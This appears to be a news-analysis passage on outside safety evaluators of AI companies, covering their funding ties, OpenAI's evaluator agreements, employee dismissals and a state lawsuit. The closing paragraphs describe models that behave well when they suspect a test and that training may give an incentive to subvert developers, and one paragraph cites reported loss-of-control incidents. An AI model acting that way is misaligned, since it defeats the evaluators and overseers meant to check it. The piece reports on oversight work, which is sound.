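METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. Even an evaluator without such ties has to stay on good terms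 with the AI companies, because they choose which evaluators get access.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says the evaluators will get "deep access" to its models, code, training data and researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators are on short pilots, can't read the company's internal messages and can speak only to some of its staff. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

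Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

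A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that outsiders it has invited in could only ask for, but it usually comes after the harm. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

A disloyal system may pass the same tests as a loyal one, but access to its training could help tell them apart. Apollo will examine both how OpenAI's models behave in tests and whether their training gave them an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. A model can behave well when it suspects a test, but it can't change the record of what its training rewarded. That record is still incomplete evidence, because training can produce aims that nobody meant to reward. Apollo plans to publish two reports. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information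 or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can disclose when OpenAI has refused.
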